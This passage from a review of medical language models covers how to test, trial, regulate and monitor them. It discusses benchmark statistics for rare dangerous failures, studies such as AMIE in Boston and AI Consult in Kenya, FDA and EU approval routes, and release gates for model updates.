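The University of Virginia study, published in October 2026, found a similar weakness using a benchmark called MedGuard. *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) reports that 16 models answered 1,000 questions on fairness, privacy, truthfulness and resistance to errors and manipulation. To test fairness, the researchers asked the models to predict a patient's healthcare costs or risk of death, then changed only the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. A model had to give the same prediction for every version.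 The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

That rule is strict, and a case with more versions is more likely to break it. Some predictions would also change if the tester asked the same question twice. A fair test also repeats the unchanged case, and counts as bias only the differences beyond those that repetition alone produces.

Lee and colleagues also trained a model on the official triage handbook, leaving out the sections that contained test cases. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on example cases, got 70.8% of the handbook's case studies right. When it was first trained on the original text for 30 passes, it got 69.4%. Using ten paraphrased copies instead raised accuracy to 76.6% after 30 passes, but accuracy fell to 63.6% with 60 passes.

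Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that training on a single document can help. The percentages are consistent with a test of 209 cases, so the best version gained only 12 correct answers, and it was the best of several tried on the same test. The result is promising for a hospital with its own protocol, but it needs to be tested on a second set of cases before anyone relies on it.

### How many cases it takes to find a rare failure

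An average score can hide a fatal mistake. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on 297 cases and 0 on three others, where its answers advise people whose airways are closing to rest at home. Its average is 0.891. A second model that never makes this mistake but gives slightly less complete answers could average 0.88 and rank lower.

Counting the failures separately is better, but a small test can easily miss them. If a model fails dangerously at a rate p, the chance that n independent cases reveal nothing is

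P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A model that harms one patient in a hundred therefore has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test with a clean record. By the usual 95% standard, no failures in 300 cases shows only that the true rate is probably below about 1%. For tests of this size, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of cases:

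| Cases without a failure | True failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At a rate of 1%, a chatbot that has 100,000 medical conversations a month would fail dangerously in 1,000 of them.

Only cases in which the failure could occur count towards the sample size. If 2% of the cases in a 300-case test involve a blocked airway, the test has six such cases, and success on all six is compatible with a failure rate of 39%. Near-copies also count for less than independent cases, because a model that misunderstands a template may fail on all its variants. In the Mount Sinai study, 501 of the 601 cases were variants of 50 templates, and the study's more than 10 million outputs don't make up for this overlap.

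Running the same case several times shows how much a model's advice varies. In tests at Mount Sinai, models gave the same category of response in all ten runs of a case 80.4% of the time. In the other 19.6%, the category varied, so a single run could have made an unsafe model look safe.

Wang and colleagues tested models on 60 cases, scoring each model by the worst of several answers to the same case. Suppose nine answers to a case score 0.9 and one scores 0.1. The average is 0.82, the expected worst of two randomly chosen answers is 0.74, and the worst of all ten is 0.1. MedGPT's score fell by about a third over ten answers, Gemini 2.5's and Qwen3's fell by two thirds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ended below 0.1. The worst of ten is too pessimistic a forecast for a single patient, who gets only one answer, but in a service with thousands of users, somebody will get that answer.

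### A minimum test plan

1. Compare the medical model with its own base model and with the best current general model the hospital could run instead. Give all of them equally good prompts and the same documents. Test the exact version that patients will use, including any compression. Lee and colleagues found that storing Qwen3-8B's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16 cut its triage accuracy from 68.9% to 43.1%, whereas Baichuan reports almost no loss for a 4-bit M3.

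2. Run every high-risk case at least ten times at the settings the product will use. Publish the average, the worst answer and the number of cases with any dangerous answer.

3. Have local clinicians write new cases after the model's training has finished, in the language its patients use, and keep them off the web. At least 300 distinct cases should contain a red flag, and in many of them the patient should mention the decisive fact only when asked. If the model fails even once, 300 cases are no longer enough to support a claim of less than 1%. With one failure the upper limit is about 1.6%.

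4. Change the patient's sex, race, age and way of writing while keeping the medical facts the same, and run unchanged copies for comparison. Where a change does matter medically, as age often does, a clinician should decide beforehand what the right answer is for each version. Report missed emergencies for each group, because a group that makes up 5% of the test hardly affects the total.

5. Let someone with no stake in the result choose the cases and grade the answers. A judge model from another company can do most of the grading if clinicians check a sample and every answer it marks as dangerous, as well as some that it marks as safe. Refusals and false statements need their own tests, as described earlier. Outside testers may find what a developer's own benchmark missed. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test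 of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, about a month after its launch. The researchers found that it might fail to direct people to emergency care in a significant number of serious cases.

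## Studies with clinicians and patients

Benchmarks use prepared cases, but real patients leave out information and misread or ignore the model's replies, and clinicians may overrule good advice or accept bad advice. Only studies with people can measure these effects, and each kind of study leaves something unmeasured.

### From actors to patient outcomes

| Type of study | What researchers can learn | What stays unknown |
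|---|---|---|
| Actors play patients from written cases | Whether the model questions a person well and reaches a known diagnosis | How it copes with people who are ill and whose problem nobody has defined yet |
| Silent running: the model works on real cases, but nobody sees its advice | How often its advice matches the care given or the final diagnosis | How patients and clinicians would respond to the advice |
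| Supervised use with patients | Whether the service works in a clinic, and how often a clinician has to step in | How safe it would be without the supervisor |
| Randomised trial of clinicians' decisions | Whether the tool changes what clinicians do | Whether patients do any better |
| Randomised trial of patient outcomes | Whether patients recover more often or come to harm | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

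A developer would normally run the studies in this table in order, from top to bottom, because a model that fails with actors shouldn't be tested with patients. Few systems have reached the type of study in the last row.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google first tested AMIE with actors playing patients. Specialists rated it above primary care doctors on most measures, but the doctors had to consult by typing, which is not how they usually work. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE with 100 patients at an academic primary care practice in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

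A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress, or potential clinical harm from the conversation, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the doctor talked to the patient and corrected any errors. None of the doctors stopped a chat, but they made remarks to patients on three occasions. On one, a doctor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency. On another, a doctor clarified when to seek emergency care, and on the third, a doctor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

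None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The study offers almost no evidence about emergencies, because clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed emergency care and none of the participants went on to need it. Someone with a swollen lip from an ACE inhibitor would probably never have reached AMIE. Two of the three remarks also concerned emergencies, which suggests that supervisors were least willing to rely on the chat alone in those cases.

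The participants were not typical of the clinic's patients. They needed a laptop or desktop computer and English as their primary language, and the study excluded pregnant patients and visits for mental health complaints. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits during the study, but the participants were younger. Of the 114 who started, 100 finished. Two of the others had to leave because the problem they wanted to discuss differed from the one on their booking and met an exclusion criterion, which seldom happens in a written case.

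Eight weeks later, doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. This diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of 98 cases, among the first three in 75% and somewhere on the list in 90%. Reviewers who didn't know the source found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their treatment plans. They rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

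That comparison is hard to interpret in either direction. The clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had read AMIE's suggestions, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's. Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's treatment plans, so reviewers could judge whether a plan seemed safe but could not observe what happened to a patient who followed it.

Real patients in the study rated AMIE lower than actors had, which suggests that tests with actors can overestimate patients' opinions of a model. Fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Doctors who read the transcripts rated its empathy and handling of concerns higher than the patients did, so a developer who uses doctors' ratings to train or test a model's bedside manner may overestimate how patients will feel about it.

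### Why people got less from chatbots than the chatbots knew

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom don't have a doctor watching and an appointment booked, as AMIE's patients did. In a randomised study from the University of Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used a general model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever sources they would normally use at home.

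When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

Many people gave the model only part of the scenario, like the person with the swollen lip who leaves out the new pill. The models usually answered anyway. A relevant condition came up in roughly two thirds of the conversations, but often among several others, and many people didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described much the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

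Bean and colleagues also had language models play the users. These simulated users did better than the human users, and their results poorly predicted how the humans would do. This is direct evidence against relying on simulated patients for the final test of a model meant for the public.

The participants were not ill, and a person in pain might read the reply either more or less carefully than they did. The models are also old now. The questions from a newer model may be better, but the person still has to notice and follow the important part of its answer.

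*But it sounded confident* tested about 100 people recruited online and found that they could not reliably spot inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot, and that disclaimers were not a dependable safeguard. The study recommends symptom-specific warnings and automatic escalation when a red flag appears. Both seem sensible because neither depends on the user doubting the answer.

There is little direct evidence about what people do after talking to a health chatbot. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, found that research on whether people follow chatbot advice or seek care relied largely on what they said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

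### The Penda studies in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes in the background. A green signal means no concern, a yellow one is optional to read, and a red one opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. The tool used GPT-4o with detailed prompts and a summary of local guidelines, but no medical fine-tuning.

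Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the AI decision-support tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in history-taking, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. For every 18 or so visits with the tool, there was one fewer visit with a diagnostic error.

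The physicians judged the visits from the clinicians' notes. AI Consult also reads these notes and points out gaps in them, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Staff of Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in the result, carried out the study. The reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians judged the visits and 22% when GPT-4.1 did. Judge models can therefore exaggerate a benefit in real clinics as well as in training.

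In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it. This difference could be due to chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Doctors decided whether treatment had failed without knowing which group the patient belonged to. Failures included patients coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis.

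| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospitalisation or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |

An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but both intervals include 1, so the trial found no clear effect. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, while the adjusted result leans in the tool's favour, probably because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the tool's group and 401 to the other, while another supplied 90 and 585. The statistical model corrects for differences between clinics and clinicians. Because the direction of the result depends on this correction, the trial is weak evidence of benefit.

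Reviewers in the trial were also more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes as appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Correct antibiotic use and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly change. Antibiotic costs fell by about 15 US cents per patient, compared with 4 cents for running the model.

Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues accept that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and that finding no difference doesn't prove equal safety. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care. When the result came out in June 2026, the NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the researchers, announced that the tool was safe, a stronger claim than the data allow. Penda already had regular audits and feedback for its clinicians, so the tool might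 help more in a clinic without them.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* also used evidence from outside the notes. Health workers at two clinics in Nigeria wrote a care plan, then revised it if they wished after feedback from a model. Physicians who examined and treated the same patients compared the two plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. These results show that the advice influenced care, but judging whether it improved care required the physicians' comparisons and the laboratory tests.

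### How far these findings apply to medically trained models

The Oxford, Penda and Boston studies all tested general models. The AMIE that talked to patients in Boston was Gemini 2.5 with prompts that guided it through a consultation, whereas the AMIE that talked to actors had gone through medical fine-tuning.

Findings about how patients and clinicians behave with general models should apply fairly well to medical models. Patients will omit facts and overlook advice whichever model they use, and clinicians will dismiss alerts that arrive at a bad moment. Error rates don't transfer in the same way, because medical training can improve the questions a model asks but can also weaken its refusals or make it overconfident. A developer therefore can't rely on a general model's safety record, even if the medical model was built from it.

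Trials of medically trained models are much harder to find. The closest is in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tests DoctorAgent-RL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 consultations, then trained it using GRPO with simulated patients, varying the number of turns allowed so that the model would learn to work under time pressure. In consultations with real patients, the model matched the diagnosis exactly in 70% of cases.

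This is a useful step because it tests whether questioning learned from a simulator works on people. But the exact-match rate doesn't show how dangerous the other 30% of diagnoses were, or whether the patients received better care. It is also unclear how much each training stage would matter with real patients. In simulated consultations, leaving out reinforcement learning lowered the average score by 6.5 points, and leaving out fine-tuning lowered it by 5.5. The version without reinforcement learning asked the most questions, so asking more questions did not mean better diagnosis.

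Most other evidence on specialised models comes from experts who read the models' output. Xu and colleagues had specialists judge DxDirector-7B on 160 real cases from a Chinese hospital. In many departments, the specialists considered its diagnosis good enough to replace a specialist's in 60% to 75% of cases. The nine departments averaged only about 18 cases each. A model that succeeds in 12 of 18 cases could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 84%.

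Zhuang and colleagues had experts assess responses from AI4Doctor, a model trained on patient records and doctors' advice. *Doctor-R1* (2025) used two physicians and five people without medical training to evaluate another consultation model, trained by reinforcement learning. The five people without medical training stood in for real patients. The doctors who preferred Google's ResidencyRL model read simulated consultations, and Liévin and colleagues say the model still needs testing with real patients.

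Claims about the large Chinese systems also go further than this kind of evidence supports. The results described earlier for MedGPT and Baichuan's models come from written questions and simulated patients. A company may have many real users, but without follow-up, usage figures can't show whether those users got the right care.

### Clinicians as a safeguard

The evidence suggests that clinicians have trouble both rejecting a model's wrong advice and accepting its right advice. Developers often answer concerns about errors by promising that a clinician will check the advice, but this works only if clinicians do both.

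Jabbour and colleagues tested the effect of wrong AI advice in a randomised trial of 457 clinicians. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing problems from written cases, with predictions from an AI model. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and showing them an explanation of each prediction did not significantly reduce this loss. *Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* cites the trial as evidence that AI guidance can increase the risk of error. The trial used an image classifier, not a conversational model, but clinicians could well find a fluent written argument harder to resist than a highlighted X-ray.

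Clinicians can also fail to benefit from a model's good advice, as the public did in the Oxford study. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have asked the model poor questions and others may have rejected good answers, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

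The Penda trial shows this with real patients. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was justified in 28.4%. Another 4.2% of the alerts were at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and clinician review protects patients from those only if the clinician rejects the advice. A single adherence rate doesn't distinguish between safe and unsafe advice, so researchers should report how often clinicians follow each.

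Part of the problem is how and when clinicians receive the advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied how a model should fit into diagnosis, in a trial with 70 clinicians. Penda refined its tool by trial and error. Clinicians had to open an early version themselves, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Alerts that came when the patient was leaving for the pharmacy were too late, because the clinician had already explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. When there were too many alerts, clinicians learned to ignore them. The final version ran automatically at each decision and interrupted only for serious concerns. Over the study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests they were learning from it.

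A model's written reasoning probably helps clinicians less than it seems to. In the Boston study, Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence grew during a conversation whether or not its diagnosis was right. They conclude that seeing the model's reasoning is unlikely to improve doctors' diagnoses. A better check is for clinicians to write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's, as the Nigerian health workers did with their care plans. This at least preserves an independent opinion, though busy clinics may not have time for it.

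Oversight also has to happen soon enough. Brodeur and colleagues describe several alternatives to live supervision. At Alan Health, a physician has to rate each chatbot reply within 15 minutes. In a simulated version of AMIE, the system only collected the history and sent its diagnosis and plan to a supervising doctor, so no patient received unchecked advice. Either would suit a prescription refill. For a person whose airway may be closing, 15 minutes is too long, so the system has to give emergency instructions at once and let the doctor review them afterwards. Live supervision avoids the delay, but a doctor who watches every chat has no time for other patients.

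None of this protects someone using a public chatbot at home.

### What an informative trial would need

A trial that compares a medical model with usual care can show whether the service helps, but not whether the medical training was worth doing. To test that, the trial should include a third group that uses the base model under the same conditions. If both models help equally, the clinic can use the base model and replace it whenever a better general model comes out.

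The trial should measure harm by counting missed emergencies, delayed care, hospital admissions and deaths. Satisfaction and the tidiness of notes are easy to measure, but both can improve without patients getting healthier. The trial also has to contact people who never came to the clinic, because a patient who relied on a cold compress and stayed at home won't appear in the clinic's records. Penda's phone calls are a good example of this kind of follow-up.

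Such outcomes are rare, which makes the trial large. For a usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of patients in each group is

n = 7.85 × D × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. D adjusts for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results, and Penda's researchers assumed it was 1.5. To detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, the formula gives about 3,500 patients per group. Penda planned for that difference and enrolled somewhat more patients to allow for losses. But halving treatment failure was a large effect to expect from an alert system. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would require about 26,000 patients per group. For hospitalisation and death, Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients. A developer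 who can't afford a trial that large should decide in advance how much extra harm the trial must rule out, and report plainly if the trial was too small to do so.

**A trial should test a fixed version of the model.** The Boston team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Flash model after 50 patients because the system had become slow. That was reasonable in a feasibility study, but it leaves only about 50 patients for each version. The Penda trial published its GPT-4o release, settings and prompt. A trial of a medically trained model should also freeze the model's weights, documents and safety filters. If the developer has to fix a dangerous fault midway, the trial should report the results from before and after the change separately.

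**Patient selection.** The trial should include older people, people who use only a phone, pregnant patients, people in distress and people who don't speak the main language well. Most importantly, it should include people who have not yet been screened for emergencies, with a clinician ready to step in. A trial limited to patients whom a nurse has already judged safe to wait can't show how the model handles patients who need urgent care.

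## Approval, release and monitoring

Whether a medical language model needs a regulator's approval depends mainly on its intended use, meaning the purpose and users the developer offers it for. The same weights can therefore count as a medical device in one product but not in another.

### When a language model is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from January, exempt software has to meet four conditions:

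1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals and leaves the decision to them.
4. It lets them check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot offered to the public for advice about symptoms such as a swollen lip fails the third condition, because the FDA counts software that gives patients or carers such recommendations as a device. However, the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

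A tool for doctors can fail the fourth condition if the decision is urgent, because the doctor has no time to check. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but it does if the prediction covers the next 24 hours. By the same logic, a tool that lists possible causes of a long-standing rash could be exempt, while one that an emergency doctor uses to judge whether a swollen lip is dangerous would be a device.

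*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) argues that language models can't meet the fourth condition, because the real basis of an answer is a calculation that no doctor can inspect, and a citation may be genuine without supporting the claim. The evidence on unfaithful reasoning supports part of this argument. But the guidance recommends a plain description of the method, the data and the validation results, along with the relevant facts about the patient. It doesn't require doctors to inspect the model's calculation. A doctor who sees the guideline passage and the patient's list of medicines can check the advice without knowing how the model produced it.

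Adding an instruction to the prompt isn't enough to keep a model within its intended use. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) told two popular models to stay within the FDA's rules for exempt software, but both readily gave the kind of advice that only a regulated device may give. Newer models may follow such instructions better, but a developer should test this in long conversations, where a general question can turn into a request for a decision.

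The FDA is still working out how to treat these products. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. According to a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the approach discussed would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Suggesting a cream for poison ivy would rank low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the grade. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments.

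### What regulators have cleared so far

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that the company calls it the first medical device software with patient-facing language models. The language model handles only the conversation. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the doses under a plan that the patient's doctor defines.

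FDA cleared UpDoc through the 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as not applicable. The agency relied on software documentation and tests of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The clearance is therefore no evidence that a language model can judge symptoms.

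US law also lets a developer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes planned changes and how the developer will test them. A change that follows the plan needs no new submission, but a major change in intended use does, as the FDA explained in its letter to UpDoc. UpDoc's plan lists changes such as new insulin products and more languages, but not retraining the language model.

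In 2025, Prof. Valmed became the first language model to receive a CE mark in the European Union as a Class IIb medical device. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes it as a decision-support tool that uses ChatGPT to search a curated database of guidelines and papers. *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* notes that the EU's AI Act, like the FDA's software guidance, mostly assumes that an algorithm stays the same after approval. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that its developer keeps retraining.

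*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) reports that Britain's device regulator has issued joint principles for machine learning with the FDA and Health Canada. Joint principles do not mean that the regulators share approvals, so a developer should ask the regulator in each market, including Britain and China, how it would classify the intended use.

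Many hospitals will fine-tune openly released weights themselves instead of buying a finished product. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that makers of base models could file confidential information about them with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that, even then, the company seeking clearance for a device would have to show independently that the device is safe and effective. The paper also treats the finished product, rather than the base model, as what should be tested. By that reasoning, a hospital that fine-tunes a model can't rely on the original developer's tests and should assume that it is responsible for the new version. Before any patient uses the model, the hospital should ask its regulator whether it also counts as the manufacturer.

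### How much clearance shows

Clearance is weak evidence that a device helps patients. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, covers the AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. The review linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only 12 had posted results. Three had evidence on outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

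The 1,357 devices in the review are AI devices in general, and 78% of them are for radiology, according to The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*. Few if any are language models. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025) dates UpDoc's clearance to 23 December, 18 days after the review's cut-off. If UpDoc was the first cleared device with a patient-facing language model, none of the 1,357 had one.

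Nobody seems to have an exact count of the language models used in other ways. The FDA says its list of AI devices is not comprehensive, and in 2025 it still planned to explore ways to tag those built on language models. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) concluded that the agency did not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, although the FDA had cleared UpDoc six months earlier. The mistake is understandable because the FDA's summary of UpDoc does not mention a language model.

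The figure of three devices probably makes the evidence look somewhat worse than it is. Alshahrani found that about a quarter of the entries on the FDA's list are imaging systems, such as scanners and ultrasound machines, and few people would expect a feature that sharpens images to be tested in a trial measuring death rates. A search can also miss a trial that doesn't name the device. But a hospital still can't treat clearance as proof of benefit. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites evidence that devices approved without clinical validation are 2.8 times more likely to be recalled.

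### Release limits in Baichuan-M4

A developer can reduce the risk by limiting what a model may do after release. Baichuan built M4 for continuing care, including follow-up visits and chronic disease, so the model has to use other software and remember patients between conversations. *Baichuan-M4* describes Baichuan-Harness, a program around the model that restricts which actions the model may take and which data it may read. This is more dependable than training alone because the program can block a forbidden action whatever the model writes. UpDoc's separate dose calculator works on the same principle. Neither design can stop the model from giving bad advice in its replies.

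M4's long-term memory accepts only confirmed facts. Suppose the person with the swollen lip says, "Maybe it was the prawns." If the system saved this as a shellfish allergy, every later consultation would treat a guess as a fact, and a doctor might blame the next swelling on food too. But the rule can also keep out important information, because an unconfirmed remark about "some new tablet" may be the most important fact in the case. A system with this rule should keep such remarks for the current conversation and ask about them.

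Baichuan also says that M4 is not meant to make final diagnoses, decide on treatment plans, write prescriptions or handle emergency and critical care. The first three exclusions are fairly easy to apply because a doctor can make those decisions. Excluding emergencies is much harder because the person with the swollen lip doesn't know it is an emergency. The model has to detect the emergency before anyone can apply the rule, so a developer who excludes emergencies still has to test how reliably the model detects them and sends people to the right place.

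Baichuan's test results don't fully support some of its claims about M4. The company treats a 15.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Hard as a sign of stronger crisis handling, but that benchmark scores written replies. It also says that better memory ensures M4 misses no important warning sign mentioned earlier. M4 scored 86.9 on the memory test, a large improvement on M3's 65.8, but it could still miss warning signs.

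### Retraining on live cases

Baichuan retrains M4 on cases from live use, in what it calls an outer loop. The retraining could correct habits the model learned from simulated patients.

But a live case doesn't come with a reliable correct answer. Suppose the model suggests an antihistamine to the person with the swollen lip without asking about medicines. The record then shows a swelling, some advice and no complaint. If the person later goes to an emergency department elsewhere, the developer may never hear about it. The case looks like a success, and training on it makes the same mistake more likely. A developer should therefore retrain only on cases in which a clinician has confirmed what happened to the patient afterwards, and should repeat the tests for memorised patient data after each retraining.

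Excluding emergencies also creates a problem for retraining. If the model hands emergencies over quickly, the live cases will contain few long conversations about them, so retraining will give it little practice at recognising danger. Retraining on thousands of routine diabetes check-ups could then improve those conversations but weaken the model's response to a blocked airway, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

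A system that learns from live cases needs a set of tests that an update must pass before release and a procedure for going back to an earlier version, but *Baichuan-M4* describes neither.

### What to rerun before an update

New weights are only one kind of update. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a device can also change through its prompts, retrieval and guardrails. The company that hosts a base model may change it too, without the medical developer having asked for it. A release gate is a fixed set of tests that every update must pass:

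| What changed | What it can damage | What to rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, or the base model behind a hosted service | Any ability, including refusals and rare emergencies | The full test plan |
| The prompt | Which questions the model asks, and when it stops asking | Whole consultations, especially those with a hidden decisive fact |
| The document collection | Doses and other advice that differ between old and new guidelines | Questions on the changed guidelines, and a sample of the others |
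| The safety filter | Answers to legitimate questions about overdoses or suicide | Harmful and harmless requests in similar wording |
| Compression of the weights | Accuracy in general | All high-risk cases, several times each |

The developer should compare the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version passes 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one passes 960. The new version may pass 35 cases that the old one failed and fail 25 that the old one passed. If three of those 25 involve a closing airway, the developer should not release the new version, even though the total went up.

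UpDoc's change plan requires a 100% pass rate in regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken anything that worked before. That is reasonable for a dose calculator, which should always give the same result for the same inputs. A conversational model varies its answers, so even a good one can occasionally fail a test. A developer can require a 100% pass rate for whatever ordinary software controls, such as unit conversions and blocked actions. For conversations, it should set a maximum acceptable failure rate before testing and investigate every dangerous failure.

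If the developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same release test cases, the model may improve only on those cases, so clinicians should replace some of them before each release. Even a good set covers only a small part of what patients may write. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency's concern that the range of possible inputs may be too large to test a representative sample. An update that passes should therefore first run alongside the old version without showing its output to users, then go to a small share of them.

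### How many conversations to review

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of samples and checks for declining performance as possible monitoring methods, and says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade. The trade makes sense for common, mild mistakes but is much riskier for rare, serious harm, because changes in rare events take a long time to detect.

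Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's conversations contain harmful advice, and an update raises this to 1%. Clinicians review n randomly chosen conversations and raise an alarm if they find at least c harmful ones. With a harm rate of p, the chance of an alarm is

P(alarm) = 1 − sum over k from 0 to c − 1 of [C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k conversations out of n. The table uses values of c that keep the chance of a false alarm to at most about 5% when the rate is still 0.5%.

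| Conversations reviewed | Harmful ones expected at 0.5% | Harmful ones expected at 1% | Alarm at | Chance of noticing the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| 500 | 2.5 | 5 | 6 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 15 | 30 | 23 | 92% |

A clinic that reviews 200 conversations would probably miss a doubling of the harm rate. Reviewing 2,000 gives a good chance of noticing it, but at 200 a week this takes ten weeks. In that time, the doubling would lead to harmful advice in more than 1,000 additional conversations at a service that handles 100,000 a month. Clinicians also overlook some harm. If they catch only 70% of it, they need to review about 2,900 conversations for a similar chance of noticing the doubling.

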